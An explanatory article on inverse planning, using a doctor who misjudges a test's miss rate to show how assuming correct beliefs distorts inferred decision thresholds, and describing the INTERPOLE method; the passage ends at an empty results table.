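# Inferring What an Agent Believes from What It Does, When Its Beliefs Are Biased

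## States, beliefs and actions

An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. What an agent does depends on what it wants and what it believes about the world, and those beliefs can be wrong. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose only goal is to deliver a pizza, but whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. Someone who saw only the landing could easily suspect that the drone had a bad goal rather than a bad map.

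Inverse planning is a family of methods for inferring the beliefs, goals or biases that would explain an agent's actions. Philosophers and psychologists had long described informally how people do this with one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, formalized the idea computationally and compared it with a common account of vision as "inverse graphics". Graphics software computes an image from a scene, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Similarly, a planner computes actions from beliefs and goals, and an observer tries to recover the beliefs and goals from the actions.

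### A doctor with a poor test

Suppose a doctor has one patient, who is either ill or healthy with equal probability and whose condition does not change while the doctor is deciding. The doctor has a test that misses 40% of ill patients and wrongly flags 40% of healthy ones. Repeated tests err independently of one another. After each result, the doctor may test again, declare the patient healthy or declare the patient ill.

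The doctor's one mistake is thinking that the test misses only 20% of ill patients. She has the false alarm rate right.

| Test result | Ill patient, actual rate | Ill patient, doctor's estimate | Healthy patient, actual rate and doctor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Negative | 40% | 20% | 60% |

The *state* is how the world actually is at a given moment, whether or not the agent can see it. Here, the state is whether the patient is ill or healthy. An *observation* is what the agent sees, here a positive or negative test result, which may be misleading. A *belief*, written b, is the probability the agent gives to each possible state. With two states, one number is enough, since a doctor who gives "healthy" a probability of 0.7 must give "ill" 0.3.

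In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) define an AI system's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from its internal model. This is weaker than the everyday notion of belief, which suggests conviction, and they remark that "credence" might be the better word. They make no claim about what goes on inside the machine. The model only has to match what the system does, much as one can predict a bear's behaviour by treating it as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce.

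The standard mathematical setting for such an agent is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which the control theorist Karl Johan Åström described in 1965. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP specifies the possible states, actions and observations, how actions change the state, how likely each observation is, and what reward each action earns in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

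Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a part that updates the belief and a *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action as a function of the belief. This split loses no relevant information, because a properly computed belief already contains everything in the past actions and observations that bears on the current state. Keeping only the most probable state would not be enough. A doctor who is 51% sure that a patient is healthy should probably test again, while one who is 99% sure should probably stop, even though both consider "healthy" the most probable state.

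A *decision boundary*, the set of beliefs at which the agent's most likely action changes, lies somewhere between those two levels of confidence. With two states, the boundary is a threshold. The doctor has two thresholds. She declares the patient healthy above the upper one, declares the patient ill below the lower one, and keeps testing in between.

The tiger problem, a well-known puzzle from the same work, shows what determines the thresholds. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, opening the door with the tiger loses 100, and listening at the doors loses 1 point and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. With a single decision left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. (At exactly 90%, the expected gain from opening is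 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening.) When the game goes on indefinitely, an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is does best to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the required margin grows from two to five.

An agent can only base its plans on how accurate it believes its hearing is. If its hearing is right 65% of the time but it believes the figure is 85%, it will stop listening at a margin of two, just as it would if the 85% were correct. An observer who knew the rewards and watched for long enough could therefore learn something about how accurate the agent believes its hearing is by counting the margin at which it stops.

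### How a belief changes

After taking an action a and seeing an observation z, the agent replaces its old belief b with a new one, b′, according to a formula that follows from the rules of probability:

b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ b(s) T(s′ | s, a) O(z | a, s′)

Here s is a possible state before the action and s′ a possible state after it. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a turns state s into s′. The observation probability O(z | a, s′) is the chance of seeing z when the agent has done a and the world is now in s′. Σₛ adds up all the ways of arriving in s′. ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent computes the right-hand side for every s′ and then rescales the results to sum to one. The process starts from a prior belief, b₁, which the agent holds before seeing anything.

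Levine reads the formula as two steps. The agent uses T to predict the state of the world after its action, then uses O to correct that prediction based on what it sees. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, but the robot stays put if it would hit a wall. It starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary squares, then moves east and does not see the goal. The prediction step shifts probability eastward, and the correction step rules out the third square. The robot's belief in the first square drops from a third to 0.10, and its beliefs in the second and fourth each rise to 0.45.

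The doctor's case is simpler because testing does not make anyone ill or well, so T leaves the state unchanged and only O affects her belief. After one negative result, the actual error rates give "healthy" a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%, while the doctor's own rates give 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. With two states, log-odds are often convenient. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the probability of one state divided by the probability of the other. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so each test result has a fixed weight. The doctor gives too much weight to both results, but more so to a negative one. One positive and one negative result should cancel out exactly, but together they leave her believing that "healthy" is more likely.

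All of this depends on whose T and O go into the formula. The classical theory assumes they are the world's. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the agent's belief represents the true probabilities of the states because the agent computes it from a correct model. That assumption is sensible for an engineer who is designing a robot and can supply the model, but strange for someone trying to understand a human being.

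In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that b₁, T and O have their true values. They use the same update formula, but the three quantities describe the decision-maker's thinking and "may freely diverge" from how the world works. They argue that requiring the true values would mean assuming that the person reasons without error from a perfectly known model of the environment, which is a strong assumption and unnecessary for explaining what the person did. Their algorithm learns the belief update and the decision boundaries together from records of behaviour. Together, b₁, T and O make up the agent's *subjective model*. In the doctor's subjective model, the prior b₁ and T are correct, and one number in O is wrong.

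### Uncertain, false and biased beliefs

Ordinary speech doesn't clearly distinguish uncertain, false and biased beliefs. A belief is uncertain if it spreads its probability over more than one state. It is false, loosely speaking, if it puts most of its probability on a state other than the actual one. It is *biased* if it differs systematically from the belief that a correct update on the same evidence would give. We can tell whether a belief is uncertain from the belief alone, but we have to compare it with the actual state to tell whether it is false, and with the correctly updated belief to tell whether it is biased.

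Before the first test, the doctor believes the patient is equally likely to be ill or not ill. This belief is accurate, since half of such patients are ill.

A colleague, by contrast, knows the test's true error rates. The colleague's patient is ill, but two tests in a row come back negative, as happens with 16% of ill patients (0.4 × 0.4). The colleague now believes the patient is probably healthy. This belief is false but unbiased, because no one could have drawn a better conclusion from those two results.

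A biased belief can also be closer to the truth than an unbiased one. If the first doctor has a healthy patient and gets one negative result, she becomes more confident that the patient is healthy than the evidence justifies. Her probability is then closer to the truth than her careful colleague's would be. The bias shows only over many patients, when fewer of those with one negative result turn out to be healthy than she expects. A single outcome, good or bad, is very weak evidence about whether an agent's beliefs are biased.

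Philosophers disagree about which errors count as bias. In *Bias*, Thomas Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Kelly counts too many things as bias, including beliefs based on misleading evidence. People who once thought that the sun goes round the earth based that belief on what they saw, and the reviewer finds it obvious that they were mistaken but not biased. The reviewer also would not call a basketball referee biased for misapplying a rule in the same way to both teams, since such a referee is incompetent but favours neither team.

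The technical sense of "biased" fits the reviewer's view of misleading evidence and Kelly's view of the referee. Like the referee, the doctor favours nobody. She may have taken the 20% figure from the manufacturer's leaflet and reasoned flawlessly from it. Her belief would still count as biased, because the correct update uses the test's true rates, but calling it biased is not a criticism of her. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) show in *More Than Irrational* that, similarly, an agent's action can be the best choice given its own belief and look poor to an observer who holds the objective one. In their model the bias comes from faulty memory rather than a wrong error rate, as when someone looks for a mislaid phone in places that make no sense to anybody else.

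Distinguishing a false belief from a biased one takes some effort. In the experiments of *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others*, participants judged how reasonable a fictitious person's decision was. Unlike that person, they knew whether the decision was factually correct, and this knowledge biased their judgments. Someone who audits a doctor's records after the correct diagnosis is known is in much the same position.

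### Working backwards

Inverse planning is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. This time the one who revises is the observer, and the evidence is what the agent did:

P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The observer wants to find the left-hand side, the probability that the agent has a certain belief and goal, given its actions. The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is the probability that an agent with that belief and goal would have acted this way. The second, the prior, is the probability the observer gave that belief and goal before seeing any action. Every term is also conditional on whatever else the observer knows about the situation, such as the test results the doctor had.

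Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks the doctor is equally likely to believe the miss rate is 40% or 20%. After two negative results, she would declare a patient healthy with probability 0.2 if she believes the rate is 40%, and 0.6 if she believes it is 20%. When she declares a patient healthy, the probability that she believes the rate is 20% rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If she does the same with another such patient, it rises to 90%.

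Actions that an agent did not take are also evidence. Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. When the figure walked round a wall that had a gap in it, viewers thought it less likely that the figure was heading for the goal that the gap would have made easy to reach. When the wall was solid, viewers learned much less from the same detour.

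Where do likelihoods such as 0.2 and 0.6 come from? They need a model of how the agent chooses, and a model of perfect choice is too brittle, because a single slip would have probability zero and would rule out even the correct hypothesis. The usual remedy is noisy-rational or *softmax* choice:

P(a | b) ∝ exp(β Q(b, a))

Q(b, a) is the value the agent can expect from taking action a when its belief is b and choosing well from then on. The agent is more likely to take actions with higher value, and β sets how much more likely. At β = 0 the agent picks at random. At β = 1 an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and at β = 3 about 20 times. As β grows further, the agent comes closer to always taking the best action. The decision boundary lies where the two best actions have equal value, and β determines how abruptly behaviour changes there.

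The drawback is that a low β can account for almost anything. Baker and colleagues note that it fits most sequences of actions moderately well and none of them closely. They imagine a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, finished an errand that nobody saw, or just be erratic. Any action that can be explained by a belief can also be explained by noise, and only a regular pattern of odd actions is evidence against noise.

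Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also explain the same action. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, a student who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. The natural explanation is that he wants a book and falsely believes that the library is open. But he may be almost certain that it is closed and need the book so badly that he goes anyway, in case it is open. If he arrives carrying a book that is due the next day, he probably knows that the library is closed and has come to use the drop box. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. Harold's walk alone does not identify his belief, because the walk is the same in all three cases. An observer has to use prior expectations and surrounding details, such as the book he is carrying, to distinguish between the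 explanations.

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, a close relative of inverse planning, is used to infer the reward function that an agent appears to be pursuing, usually by assuming that the agent chooses nearly optimally. Hüyük and colleagues point out that when the agent cannot see the state, these methods typically also assume that its beliefs are unbiased. Inverse planning can be used to infer those beliefs, among other things.

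Not all inverse planning uses that freedom. In their 2009 maze study, Baker and colleagues assumed that the moving figure could see everything, so they set its belief equal to the environment. This gives a *state-based explanation*, which uses the true state, or beliefs computed from the true environment, in place of the agent's own beliefs. The assumption is harmless for a figure in a small maze in plain view. If we explained Harold's walk this way, we would have to assume he knows that the library is closed, and we could explain the walk only by supposing that he had some reason for wanting to visit a locked door.

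## Why the true state gives the wrong decision boundary

A state-based explanation of Harold's walk is easy to reject. The same kind of explanation looks sensible for the doctor and fits her records almost perfectly, but it gives a badly wrong estimate of her standard of proof.

Suppose an analyst has those records, which list each patient's test results in order and what the doctor did after each one. The analyst wants to know how sure the doctor has to be before declaring a patient healthy.

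The doctor acts on her own belief, so she will treat two patients alike if she is equally confident that each is ill, even if only one of them is. The analyst cannot see her belief and has to compute one from the test results. Using the test's true error rates gives the belief a well-informed doctor would have held, which differs from hers. The analyst then chooses the threshold on the computed belief that best reproduces her actions. Because the error rates are fixed, the analyst can account for any difference between the two beliefs only by shifting the threshold.

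*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) allows for faults in an agent's beliefs as well as in its choices. The vast majority of the earlier methods it surveys for learning from behaviour assume that the agent is ideal or close to it. An analyst who assumes that an agent forms its beliefs faultlessly must attribute every oddity in its behaviour to how it acts on those beliefs.

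### Two negative tests

Suppose the doctor declares a patient healthy as soon as she is 90% sure, and a patient's first two tests come back negative.

| Negative results so far | Doctor's confidence that the patient is healthy | Confidence by the true error rates | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | Tests again |
| 1 | 75% | 60% | Tests again |
| 2 | 90% | 69% | Declares the patient healthy |

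She kept testing after one negative result and stopped after two, so her threshold must be higher than her confidence after one and no higher than her confidence after two. Under the error rates she believes, the threshold is between 75% and 90%. Under the true rates, it is between 60% and 69%. The two ranges do not overlap, so any threshold the analyst picks from the lower range is wrong. More patients with two negative results would not help, because each would give the same two ranges.

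We can calculate how far the threshold moves using log-odds. The doctor believes a negative result is three times as likely from a healthy patient as from an ill one (0.6 / 0.2), so each negative result adds 1.099 to her log-odds of "healthy". By the true rates it is only 1.5 times as likely, which adds 0.405. After any run of negative results, the analyst's log-odds are therefore 37% of the doctor's. Her 90% threshold, which is 2.197 in log-odds, becomes 0.811, or 69%. For patients with only negative results, this lower threshold reproduces her actions exactly, so the analyst can't detect the error from the quality of the fit. Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor with the same error rates, and a method that first estimated the test's true rates inferred a threshold of about 70% when hers was about 90%.

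Using the true rates can also make a doctor's standard of proof look too high. Suppose a more sceptical doctor thinks that the test misses 50% of ill patients and stops after five negative results in a row. Five negatives give a confidence of only 71% by that doctor's own rates, but 88% by the true rates. The sceptic requires about 70% confidence and the first doctor requires 90%, but an analyst who compared them using the true rates would conclude that the sceptic has the higher standard.

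Even a single doctor's two thresholds can shift by different amounts. Suppose the first doctor also wants to be 90% sure before she declares a patient ill. Three positive results in a row leave her 89% sure, so she waits for a fourth. Under the true rates, the probability of illness is 77% after three positives and 84% after four. The analyst would find that she wants at least 77% confidence to call someone ill but no more than 69% to call someone healthy, and might well conclude that she is too eager to send patients home, even though she holds both diagnoses to the same standard.

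### Telling the doctor the true miss rate

Suppose the hospital notices that too many of the patients she clears turn out to be ill. If she is wrong about the test's miss rate, the hospital should tell her the true rate, but if her standard of proof is too low, it should ask her for a higher one.

The two diagnoses lead to different predictions about what she will do once she knows that the test misses 40% of ill patients. If she had the wrong rates in mind before, each negative result will now add 0.405 to her log-odds and each positive will subtract the same amount. She will need six more negatives than positives to reach 2.197, since 2.197 / 0.405 is about 5.4. Even if her threshold were only just above 75%, she would need a margin of three. If she was already using the true rates, as the state-based account assumes, the news should make almost no difference and she should go on stopping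 at a margin of two. The hospital could see which prediction was right within a few patients.

A hospital that wrongly thought her standard was below 70% might tell her to be at least 90% sure before clearing anyone. This would change nothing, because she believes she is already that sure. If the hospital demanded 99%, she would wait for five negatives in a row, but 12% of the patients she then cleared would still be ill.

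The prediction of six assumes that her target stays at 90%, and it might not. If she requires the same certainty to conclude "ill", a margin of six takes about 25 tests per patient on average. She may decide that this is too many and settle for less certainty. How much certainty is worth seeking depends partly on how informative an agent believes further observations will be.

In the tiger problem, though, this effect is small. The agent listens until it is about 97% sure when its hearing is 85% accurate, and about 96% sure when its hearing is 65% accurate. The margin it needs still more than doubles.

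*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) reports an experiment on AI agents that had failed to take in something they had observed. The researchers changed the agents' beliefs by hand to match the actual environment, and success rates rose markedly, both for agents trained on examples and for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Evidently, the agents could reason well enough to do the tasks, but their false beliefs had held them back. This is weaker evidence than the doctor's case would give, because the researchers supplied the correct state rather than a better error rate, and measured success rather than the position of a boundary. But it does show that correcting a belief can change an agent's behaviour a great deal without changing its goals.

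### Three kinds of state-based explanation

An analyst can leave out the agent's beliefs in several ways, and they do not all mislead in the same way.

The crudest method is to tabulate actions against the true state. Suppose the analyst later learns who was ill, and the records cover 500 ill patients and 500 healthy ones. Two negatives in a row occur for 16% of the ill patients and 36% of the healthy ones, so the doctor clears 80 ill and 180 healthy patients at the second test. Someone who read these percentages as her policy would think she acted largely at random and paid little attention to whether her patients were ill.

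But her rule is strict, and all the randomness comes from the test. She clears every patient with two negatives and no patient with one negative and one positive. If the test really missed only 20% of ill patients, the same doctor following the same rule would clear 4% of them at the second test instead of 16%. The table therefore describes the doctor and her equipment together, and it contains no threshold because it doesn't record how sure she was.

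Analysts often treat the remaining variation as noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that people's departures from the best choice often come from lasting false beliefs, poor planning and biases such as preferences that change between now and later, rather than from random error. Errors from a false belief keep pointing in the same direction, so they don't average out over many observations as random errors do, and more data makes the analyst more confident of the wrong answer.

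A more sophisticated approach is to fit a reward function while assuming that the agent is well informed. But if the doctor could see whether her patients were ill, she would have no reason to test them, so the analyst would have to suppose that she enjoys testing. The analyst would also have to suppose that she either wanted to clear the ill patients she cleared or did so by accident.

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give an example of the same mistake. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Each explanation implies different preferences, but an analyst who assumes full information rules out the first two from the start.

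In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski describes a less obvious case from research on who goes to college. Some economists assumed that young people consider their own ability when judging how much education will raise their earnings, while others assumed that they do not. If young people ignore their ability but a researcher assumes otherwise, the researcher will believe that some students expect much higher returns than others. When these students make similar choices, the researcher may conclude that they do not care about the financial return to education.

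Economists who study discrimination can make this mistake too. An employer may turn down applicants from one group out of dislike or because of a belief about their productivity. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) represent dislike as a higher hiring threshold for that group. They show that if researchers assume the employer's beliefs are accurate, any discrimination caused by false beliefs will look like a difference in thresholds. Only 6.7% of the papers they reviewed, from ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018, allowed for inaccurate beliefs in the analysis. The distinction matters for policy because accurate information could help an employer who is mistaken, but would do little about dislike.

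The same problem arises when people rate an AI system's behaviour, because they are rating what they believe it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* therefore uses a model of the person's beliefs to infer what they value from their ratings.

Choosing that model takes judgement because many different models can be compatible with the same values and ratings, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also points out.

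The subtlest approach is to treat the agent as uncertain but compute its beliefs from the true dynamics, as in the example of the two negative tests. An analyst can do this without noticing, because it is natural to estimate the test's error rates from the records, compute the doctor's beliefs from those rates, and then fit her thresholds. But how often the test comes back positive depends on the test and the patients, not on what the doctor thinks of the test. Better estimates therefore bring the analyst closer to the true error rates, while the doctor's behaviour depends on the rates she believes.

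The error also distorts what she seems to value. Suppose she could order no more tests and had to declare the patient healthy or ill. A 90% threshold for "healthy" would mean that she considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a false alarm (0.9 / 0.1). The 69% threshold inferred from the true rates would mean that she considers it only 2.25 times as bad, which is a quarter of the actual ratio.

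Assuming that an agent's beliefs are correct is attractive mainly because it leaves only the agent's preferences to infer. Manski considers the assumption "implausible in the extreme" in many settings, because people trying to learn the true probabilities face the same difficulties as the researchers who study them. For example, economists disagree about how much education raises earnings, so it is unlikely that every eighteen-year-old knows.

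A nearly correct model of the agent's beliefs does not guarantee a nearly correct account of its preferences, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. If the analyst's transition probabilities differ at all from the ones the agent plans with, then under the standard models of choice, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward is within any distance below 0.5 of the true one.

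Some large changes to the rewards cancel out under one set of probabilities but not under another. Suppose the analyst thinks that an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Adding a million points to one outcome and subtracting a million from the other then leaves the action's expected value unchanged, so the analyst cannot tell from behaviour whether the agent's rewards include this difference. But if the agent believes the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the same change shifts the expected value it calculates by 20,000 points.

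By contrast, Skalse and Abate report that a wrong value of β, the noise setting in softmax choice, does no such harm. Their theorem deals with agents that see the state and have the wrong T, whereas the doctor has the wrong O. It also concerns the worst case, and an analyst who can rule out strange reward functions in advance may avoid that case. Still, it gives little reason to expect small errors about an agent's beliefs to have only small effects.

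### When both explanations predict equally well

Someone who only wants to predict the doctor's behaviour may not care where her threshold really is. If the laboratory wants to know how many tests she will order next month, and neither the test nor her training will change, the state-based account is good enough. It is also simpler, because nobody has to guess what she believes.

The two accounts do predict different actions for some long records. Suppose a patient's results alternate for six tests, starting with a positive, and the seventh is negative. By her own rates, the doctor is now 91% sure that the patient is healthy, so she stops testing. By the true rates, the probability that the patient is healthy is 60%, the same as after a single negative result, when she kept testing. No single threshold on the analyst's belief can produce both actions. But such records are fairly unusual,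 and an analyst who allows for noisy choices can dismiss the doctor's unexpected actions as mistakes.

Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An analyst who thinks the person simply likes boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. Another analyst who understands the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily do worse.

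A wrong estimate of the doctor's threshold can lead to wrong predictions when conditions change. Suppose the hospital buys a new test that errs 20% of the time in each direction, and the doctor knows this. One negative result will make her 80% sure that a patient is healthy. If her threshold were below 70%, as the state-based account has it, she would stop testing. Since it is actually 90%, she will test again. An analyst who had checked predictions only against the old test would have had no reason to expect this.

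### Outcomes depend on the true state

A stronger objection is that illness harms patients whatever their doctor believes. In the example above, the doctor clears 260 patients after two negative results, and 80 of them (31%) are ill, though she believes that 10% are. Anyone who has to decide whether her patients are safe should use the 31%, because her reasons for clearing them don't change how many are ill.

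This is a good reason to record the true state, but not to use it in place of her belief. The gap between 31% and 10% shows that she is biased, and the analyst can measure it only with both figures. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which the real decisions of doctors, judges and managers reveal such systematic mistakes in their predictions, and derives a statistical test for them.

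The hospital cannot decide what to do from the outcome figure alone. Another doctor might know the test's true error rates and accept 65% confidence. That doctor would also stop after two negatives, and 31% of the patients cleared would again be ill. If the hospital gave both doctors the true miss rate and both kept their standards, the figure would fall to 8% for the doctor who wants to be 90% sure and stay at 31% for the other.

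## Learning the belief update and the decision boundary together

To tell these two doctors apart from their records, the hospital has to work out how each doctor's confidence changes with every test result and how much confidence each one requires. Hüyük and colleagues posed the problem this way in *Explaining by Imitating*, which they presented in 2021 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They called their method INTERPOLE, short for "interpretable policy learning".

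Similar earlier work, such as that of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, allowed for false beliefs when inferring people's preferences. INTERPOLE instead searches for the prior, transition probabilities, observation probabilities and decision boundaries that together best account for the records. It does not require knowing the test's true error rates or running experiments on patients.

The analyst has to supply the list of possible states, such as "ill" and "healthy". Hüyük and colleagues consider this reasonable because the list only has to match the categories doctors think in, even if the actual disease is far more complicated, and the medical literature often makes those categories clear.

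### From beliefs to actions

INTERPOLE gives every action a point in the space of beliefs, called the action's *mean vector*. The closer the agent's belief lies to an action's point, the more likely the agent is to take that action:

π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²) / Σₐ′ exp(−η‖b − μₐ′‖²)

π(a | b) is the probability of action a when the belief is b, μₐ is the mean vector of action a, and ‖b − μₐ‖ is the straight-line distance between b and μₐ. The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. η sets how noisy the choice is, like β in softmax choice.

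Two actions are equally likely when the belief is equally far from their points, so with two states the boundary lies halfway between the two points. Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor whose point for "test again" is 0.5 and whose point for "declare healthy" is 1.3, on a scale where 1 means certainty that the patient is healthy. The boundary between these actions is therefore at 0.9.

The points only position the boundaries, so they can lie outside the range of possible beliefs, for example at 1.3. If "declare healthy" were capped at 1 while "test again" stayed at 0.5, the boundary could not be above 0.75.

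With three states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for believing that all three are equally likely. The beliefs equally far from two points form a straight line, so straight lines divide the triangle into regions, one for each action.

How sharply behaviour changes at a boundary depends on η and on the distance between the points. The simulated doctor has η = 10, and her log-odds of stopping rather than testing again are 32 × (p − 0.9), where p is her confidence that the patient is healthy. She stops less than 1% of the time when she is 75% sure and half the time when she is 90% sure. If she thinks the test misses 20% of ill patients, three negative results in a row leave her 96% sure, and she then stops 89% of the time.

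### Fitting beliefs and actions at the same time

To compare possible explanations, INTERPOLE needs to know how probable each one makes the records. For one patient, the probability is a product of two parts:

P(actions, results, states | θ) = [Πₜ π(aₜ | bₜ)] × [b₁(s₁) Πₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) O(zₜ | aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

θ stands for everything the method has to learn, which is b₁, T, O, η and the mean vectors. Πₜ multiplies the terms for all the steps t. The action terms, in the first bracket, give the probability that the doctor would have done what she did, given her belief at each step. The observation terms, in the second, give the probability of the patient's states and test results. For many patients, the analyst multiplies the products together.

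The records don't include the doctor's belief bₜ, so INTERPOLE computes it from b₁, T and O with the usual update formula. The same error rates therefore appear in both brackets. They describe how often the test is wrong when they appear in the observation terms, and what the doctor concludes from the test when they appear in the action terms.

If we maximised only the observation terms and fitted a threshold afterwards, we would get the state-based explanation, with its threshold of about 70%. INTERPOLE maximises the whole product, so it can return error rates that predict the test results less well if they predict the doctor's actions much better.

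Some records do favour the doctor's own rates. Suppose one patient has two negative results, and another has a positive followed by three negatives. By the true rates, one positive cancels one negative, so both patients are 69% likely to be healthy. A policy based on those rates must be equally likely to declare either patient healthy. The simulated doctor, using the rates she believes, is 90% sure the first patient is healthy and 93% sure the second is, so she stops half the time with the first and 73% of the time with the second. More than a tenth of her patients reach three negatives and one positive, so the difference would be easy to see in a thousand records.

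The action terms, however, are about as high as they can be at the error rates the doctor believes, so a small change in the rates barely lowers them. If the change is towards the true rates, it also raises the observation terms, because it makes the test results more probable. The best fit therefore lies slightly closer to the true rates than her beliefs do. More records do not close this gap, because they add to both sets of terms. INTERPOLE is thus not guaranteed to recover a biased doctor's exact beliefs even with unlimited data, though the error can be small if her actions depend strongly on her beliefs.

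The analyst also does not know the patients' true states, so INTERPOLE uses a version of *expectation-maximisation*, a standard technique for incomplete data that alternates between filling in what is missing and improving the estimate. It starts with random values for b₁, T and O and with mean vectors near the centre of the belief space.

In the expectation step, the method uses its current estimate to calculate the probability of each possible history of hidden states. A forward-backward procedure combines the evidence from before and after each moment. The method then averages the logarithm of the full likelihood over the possible histories, weighted by these probabilities. The probabilities are the analyst's and differ from the doctor's belief. When the doctor decides whether to order a third test, her belief can depend only on the results of the first two, whereas the analyst can also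 use the results of the fourth and fifth.

In the maximisation step, the method adjusts θ to increase this average plus the logarithm of the prior, which expresses the analyst's initial expectations about θ. It then repeats the expectation step with the new estimate, and stops when it can find no further improvement.

The result is a single most probable θ, which does not show how many other combinations would fit nearly as well. As with other methods of this type, the search may stop at an estimate that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

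### Why INTERPOLE leaves out rewards

A more conventional approach would replace the mean vectors with rewards and assume the doctor chooses noisily among the actions with the highest expected value. This would explain why her threshold is where it is. Hüyük and colleagues decided against it partly because doctors may not choose optimally and partly because the calculation is too hard.

The maximisation step needs a gradient, which measures how much the probability of each action would change if, say, the believed miss rate were slightly higher. This gradient is easy to compute with mean vectors. A change in the believed miss rate alters the belief after the first test, which alters the belief after the second, and so on. The method can trace this effect through the sequence by *backpropagation through time*, the technique used to train recurrent neural networks.

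In a model with rewards, the probability of an action depends on Q(b, a), the value of taking that action and choosing well from then on. If the doctor thought the test was slightly less accurate, she would expect to learn less from every future test, so the value of testing would change at every belief she might later hold. Hüyük and colleagues show that computing a single gradient is at least as hard as solving a POMDP, and the maximisation step needs many gradients.

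Ordinary POMDP solvers save work by relying on a function of the belief being convex, which means that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The corresponding function in the gradient calculation need not be convex, so this shortcut fails. Hüyük and colleagues give an example with two states and one action, in which the function is 0 when the agent gives "ill" a probability of 0.5 or 1, but 0.05 when the probability is 0.75.

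Other methods avoid the gradient by sampling many candidate rewards, but this is slow and approximate. Without rewards, the mean vectors can show that a doctor stops at 90%, but not whether she would still want 90% if testing became more expensive or she learned the true miss rate. A hospital planning to retrain her would need to know this, though someone auditing past decisions may not.

### An unbiased doctor and a biased one

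Hüyük and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, where they knew exactly what the simulated doctor believed. Both use a test with the same 40% error rates as before. The doctor knows these rates in DIAG, but in BIAS she thinks the miss rate is 20%. (The paper's appendix mistakenly swaps the state and the test result in the symbol for the miss rate, but the main text makes the meaning clear.) Both doctors have a 90% boundary for either diagnosis and start out believing that each patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy. The researchers generated 100 patient records for DIAG and 1,000 for BIAS.

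In both simulations, INTERPOLE received the correct values of T and η. In BIAS it also received the doctor's prior, because training had shown that different combinations of prior and error rates could fit equally well. BIAS therefore tests whether the method can recover the believed error rates and the mean vectors when the rest is given.

They compared INTERPOLE with four other methods:

- A recurrent neural network learned to predict the doctor's next action directly from the patient's history.
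- A two-stage method estimated the test's true error rates, kept them fixed, and then fitted mean vectors to the doctor's actions.
- Another two-stage method did the same but fitted rewards.
- A sampling method estimated the environment and the rewards jointly.

The method that fits mean vectors in two stages gives the cleanest comparison with INTERPOLE because both represent the doctor's policy in the same way. The main difference is that the two-stage method gets its error rates from the test results alone.

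The researchers measured three kinds of error. The belief error compares the doctor's beliefs with the inferred ones, and the policy error does the same for the probabilities of her actions. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. The stopping-time error is the difference between when the learned model stops testing and when the doctor does. The table shows belief and policy errors in thousandths.

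| Method | Belief error, DIAG | Belief error, BIAS | Policy error, DIAG | Policy error, BIAS | Stopping-time error, DIAG | Stopping-time error, BIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
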